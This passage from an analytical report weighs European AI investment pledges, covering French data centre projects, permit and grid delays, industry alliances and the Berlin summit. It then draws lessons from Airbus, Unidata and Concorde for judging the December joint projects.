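Local authorities reopened the Bosquel site in northern France to other bidders, and by June they had chosen a joint venture between the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the French company Sesterce (StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026)). The site then became part of a new and larger pledge by SoftBank to invest up to 75 billion euros in 5 gigawatts of French data centres, starting with 45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain by 2031, according to The Decoder's *SoftBank plans 75 billion euro AI data center buildout in France*. Adding the 2025 pledges to those of 2026 therefore counts the Bosquel site twice.

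SoftBank's plan has made some progress but is still at an early stage. The French electricity company EDF has named SoftBank its preferred bidder for a 400-megawatt data centre on the site of an old power station at Bouchain. The project still needs permits, financing and construction. Macron had courted SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, in person, and Son told a French newspaper that he was "very impressed" by the president's commitment, Fortune (2026) reported. Most of the construction will still remain to be done when Macron leaves office.

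The sums are also hard to compare. SoftBank's pledge is 15 billion euros a gigawatt, whereas Arthur Mensch's estimate is roughly 50 billion dollars a gigawatt. SoftBank's figure probably covers land, buildings and power equipment but few of the chips, which someone else would have to buy. The Emirati fund MGX announced 50 billion euros for one gigawatt, so its figure probably includes the chips.

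MGX and its partners, including Mistral, are planning their campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Environmental groups have brought six legal challenges against the project, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Le Monde article. Such challenges don't always succeed, but lenders tend to wait for the courts to decide.

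Mistral's own facility exists, though at 44 megawatts it is much smaller. It may be the second project that Fluidstack left in March, which was also south of Paris and had ties to Mistral. Mistral borrowed the 830 million dollars for its facility's processors that same month. If it is the same project, it continued after Fluidstack left because Mistral needed the computing power and was willing to take over.

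It is too early to call the 109 billion a failure. According to the head of Iliad, authorising an AI data centre in France takes two and a half years (Lellouche, 2026, *Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France*). At that pace, a developer who applied on the day of Macron's announcement would get permission in August 2027, so one wouldn't expect many finished buildings by December 2026. Fluidstack's original date also looks unrealistic, unless the company had found a way round the usual procedure.

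The electricity connection can take even longer, up to nine years in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, according to Loupia (2026), in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center*. Part of the delay comes from phantom projects, which hold places in the grid operator's queue but may never be built. An empty pledge may therefore delay a competitor who has the money and the customers. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reported that officials and investors were already warning in June that grid limits and permits could also hold up the newer pledges.

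The French government has at least followed up. In January 2026 the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, called in the companies behind the projects and the grid operator RTE (Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026)). Such meetings can resolve a dispute over a power line, but a developer can still leave France for a better contract in Texas.

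### The alliance of 60 companies and the Berlin summit

The EU AI Champions Initiative, the alliance of some 60 companies from the same Paris summit, most closely resembles the Tech Creators. Airbus, Siemens and Mistral belong to both. Its members promised to speed up European AI by "coordinating efforts across technology, industry, capital, and policy", Agence Europe reported, and they asked for drastically simpler rules. The promise had no deadline or measure of success, so no one can show that the members broke it.

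The initiative has had more visible success in influencing regulation. It organised the July 2025 letter asking for a pause in the AI Act, and EU negotiators have since agreed to a shorter delay. Others wanted the delay too, so the initiative can't claim all the credit. It is much easier for 60 companies to agree on what governments should do than on what to build together and who should pay. The Tech Creators also began with an appeal to governments, seven months before they announced any joint projects.

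On 18 November 2025 Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. The 18 partnerships announced there were worth one billion euros in total, an average of about 56 million each. AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) attributed the partnerships to "an EU initiative for promoting the technology", which was almost certainly the AI Champions Initiative. Besides SAP and Mistral, the companies included Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and the insurer Allianz. Merz also said that companies were pledging 12 billion euros for Europe's digital future, but he named no companies, projects or dates, so there is no way to check whether they spent the money.

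The best-documented partnership, between SAP, Mistral and the two governments, was to bring AI into public administration. The partners aimed to sign a binding framework agreement by the middle of 2026. In 2025 that was a good sign, because it gave outsiders a date to hold them to, but the terms of the partnership are still not public. Little information is available about most of the other deals. Companies often keep quiet about work that is going well, so the silence is only weak evidence of failure. But without more information, the billion euros from Berlin can't serve as proof that this kind of summit works.

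### Why Airbus worked

Supporters of joint European projects usually bring up Airbus, one of the eight companies, which began as such a project. In 1969, just after Britain withdrew from the plan, France and West Germany agreed to build the A300, a wide-body airliner for short and medium distances. The aircraft entered service in 1974 but sold badly, and for about a year and a half in the mid-1970s Airbus won no orders. In 1977 it lent four aircraft to the American airline Eastern for six months for free. Eastern liked them and ordered 23. Airbus did not deliver more airliners in a year than Boeing until 2003. Hubert, who would like to see something similar for cloud services, warns that the birth of Airbus was "painful and slow".

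Four conditions helped it get that far. The partners had one product, so engineers in Toulouse and Hamburg could tell whether their parts fitted together. They had one customer base, because airlines everywhere want much the same thing from an airliner. Air France and Lufthansa, both under state control at the time, were early buyers. Governments lent most of the development money and recovered it through a levy on each aircraft sold, so if an aircraft sold poorly, the governments lost money but the company survived.

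The fourth condition was a shared company. In 1970 the French and German manufacturers founded Airbus Industrie, which sold the aircraft and dealt with the customers, so an airline with a broken aircraft had one company to call. Under its French legal form, the members were liable for each other's debts in the venture, which made it expensive to leave.

It is hard to tell from one success which of these conditions mattered, but two other projects from the same period offer useful comparisons. In 1973 Siemens, the Dutch company Philips and the French computer maker CII formed Unidata to develop a common range of computers that could compete with IBM's. The partners had political support and divided the work sensibly, but each kept its own business and could leave. In 1975 the French government chose instead to merge CII with a partly American-owned company, and Unidata collapsed.

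Concorde had the opposite problem. France and Britain signed a treaty in 1962 with no exit clause, paid for everything, and got a technically brilliant aircraft that only their own national airlines bought. A binding commitment can ensure that partners finish a product, but it doesn't create demand for it.

As a whole, the December pact meets none of the four conditions. It covers several products for different groups of customers, and the announcement included neither a shared company nor a public loan. The comparison is a little harsh, because eight companies don't need a single product if each project can succeed on its own. The aircraft project does have one product and one customer base, but both belong to Airbus and did not come from the pact.

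Copying Airbus in AI would be difficult even with the right conditions. Airbus went on building versions of the A300 until 2007, so governments could wait decades to be repaid. AI chips and models become outdated much faster. An AI company that went a year and a half without orders, as Airbus did, would have to replace much of its equipment before it found its first big customer. Long-term public loans suit the parts of the business that change slowly, such as power lines, buildings and perhaps chip design, better than models.

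### Applying the record to the December projects

Signed customers seem to be the best sign that a pledge will survive. Catena-X had carmakers that wanted the data, and Mistral needed its data centre for its own models. Fluidstack followed its customers to the United States. The pattern also fits the public supercomputers that the EU and its member states bought for themselves. A named site is a weaker sign. The Bosquel project had a site, a price, a date and a memorandum with the state, but the developer still left.

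A single responsible body also helps if it has something to sell, as Airbus and Cofinity-X show. Gaia-X had an association with a chief executive, but the association had no service to offer. Publishing progress probably doesn't make a project succeed, but it lets outsiders notice trouble early, and companies that expect to do well have less reason to avoid publishing. With so few cases, these are rules of thumb. The features also tend to occur together, since a project with customers soon needs a site and someone in charge.

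The table shows how the joint projects fare on the four features. Most of the favourable entries come from deals the companies made before the summit.

| Project | Named site | Signed customers | Responsible body | Progress that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | None for the December project | ASML and four others, through Mistral's earlier sale | Mistral, in practice | Mistral's target of 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 |
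| Chip design centres | None | None public | None public | None |
| Low-emission aircraft | Matters little | None public | Airbus | None for the AI work |
| Vehicle design and safety models | Matters little | BMW | BMW and Mistral, in practice | Mistral's crash model, due in January 2027 |

The vehicle models are the most likely to produce results. BMW has the data and a use for the models, and the work needs neither a new building nor a grid connection. The computing project will probably produce something too, though later or smaller than planned. Mistral still has less than half the capacity it wants by the end of next year. Customers who can't leave early will help it borrow for the rest, but they won't shorten the wait for electricity. Airbus will surely use AI to design its next airliner with or without a pact, so that project is likely to go ahead but will be hard to credit to the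 summit.

The chip design centres look most like Gaia-X. Companies from different industries have agreed on an attractive general aim, but each may want something different. For example, BMW might want a chip for driver assistance by 2030, and Airbus one that it can certify and still buy in 2050. Based on the record so far, the four probably have a less than even chance of running a shared centre by 2030. That chance would rise considerably if they founded a company to run the centres and BMW ordered the first chip.
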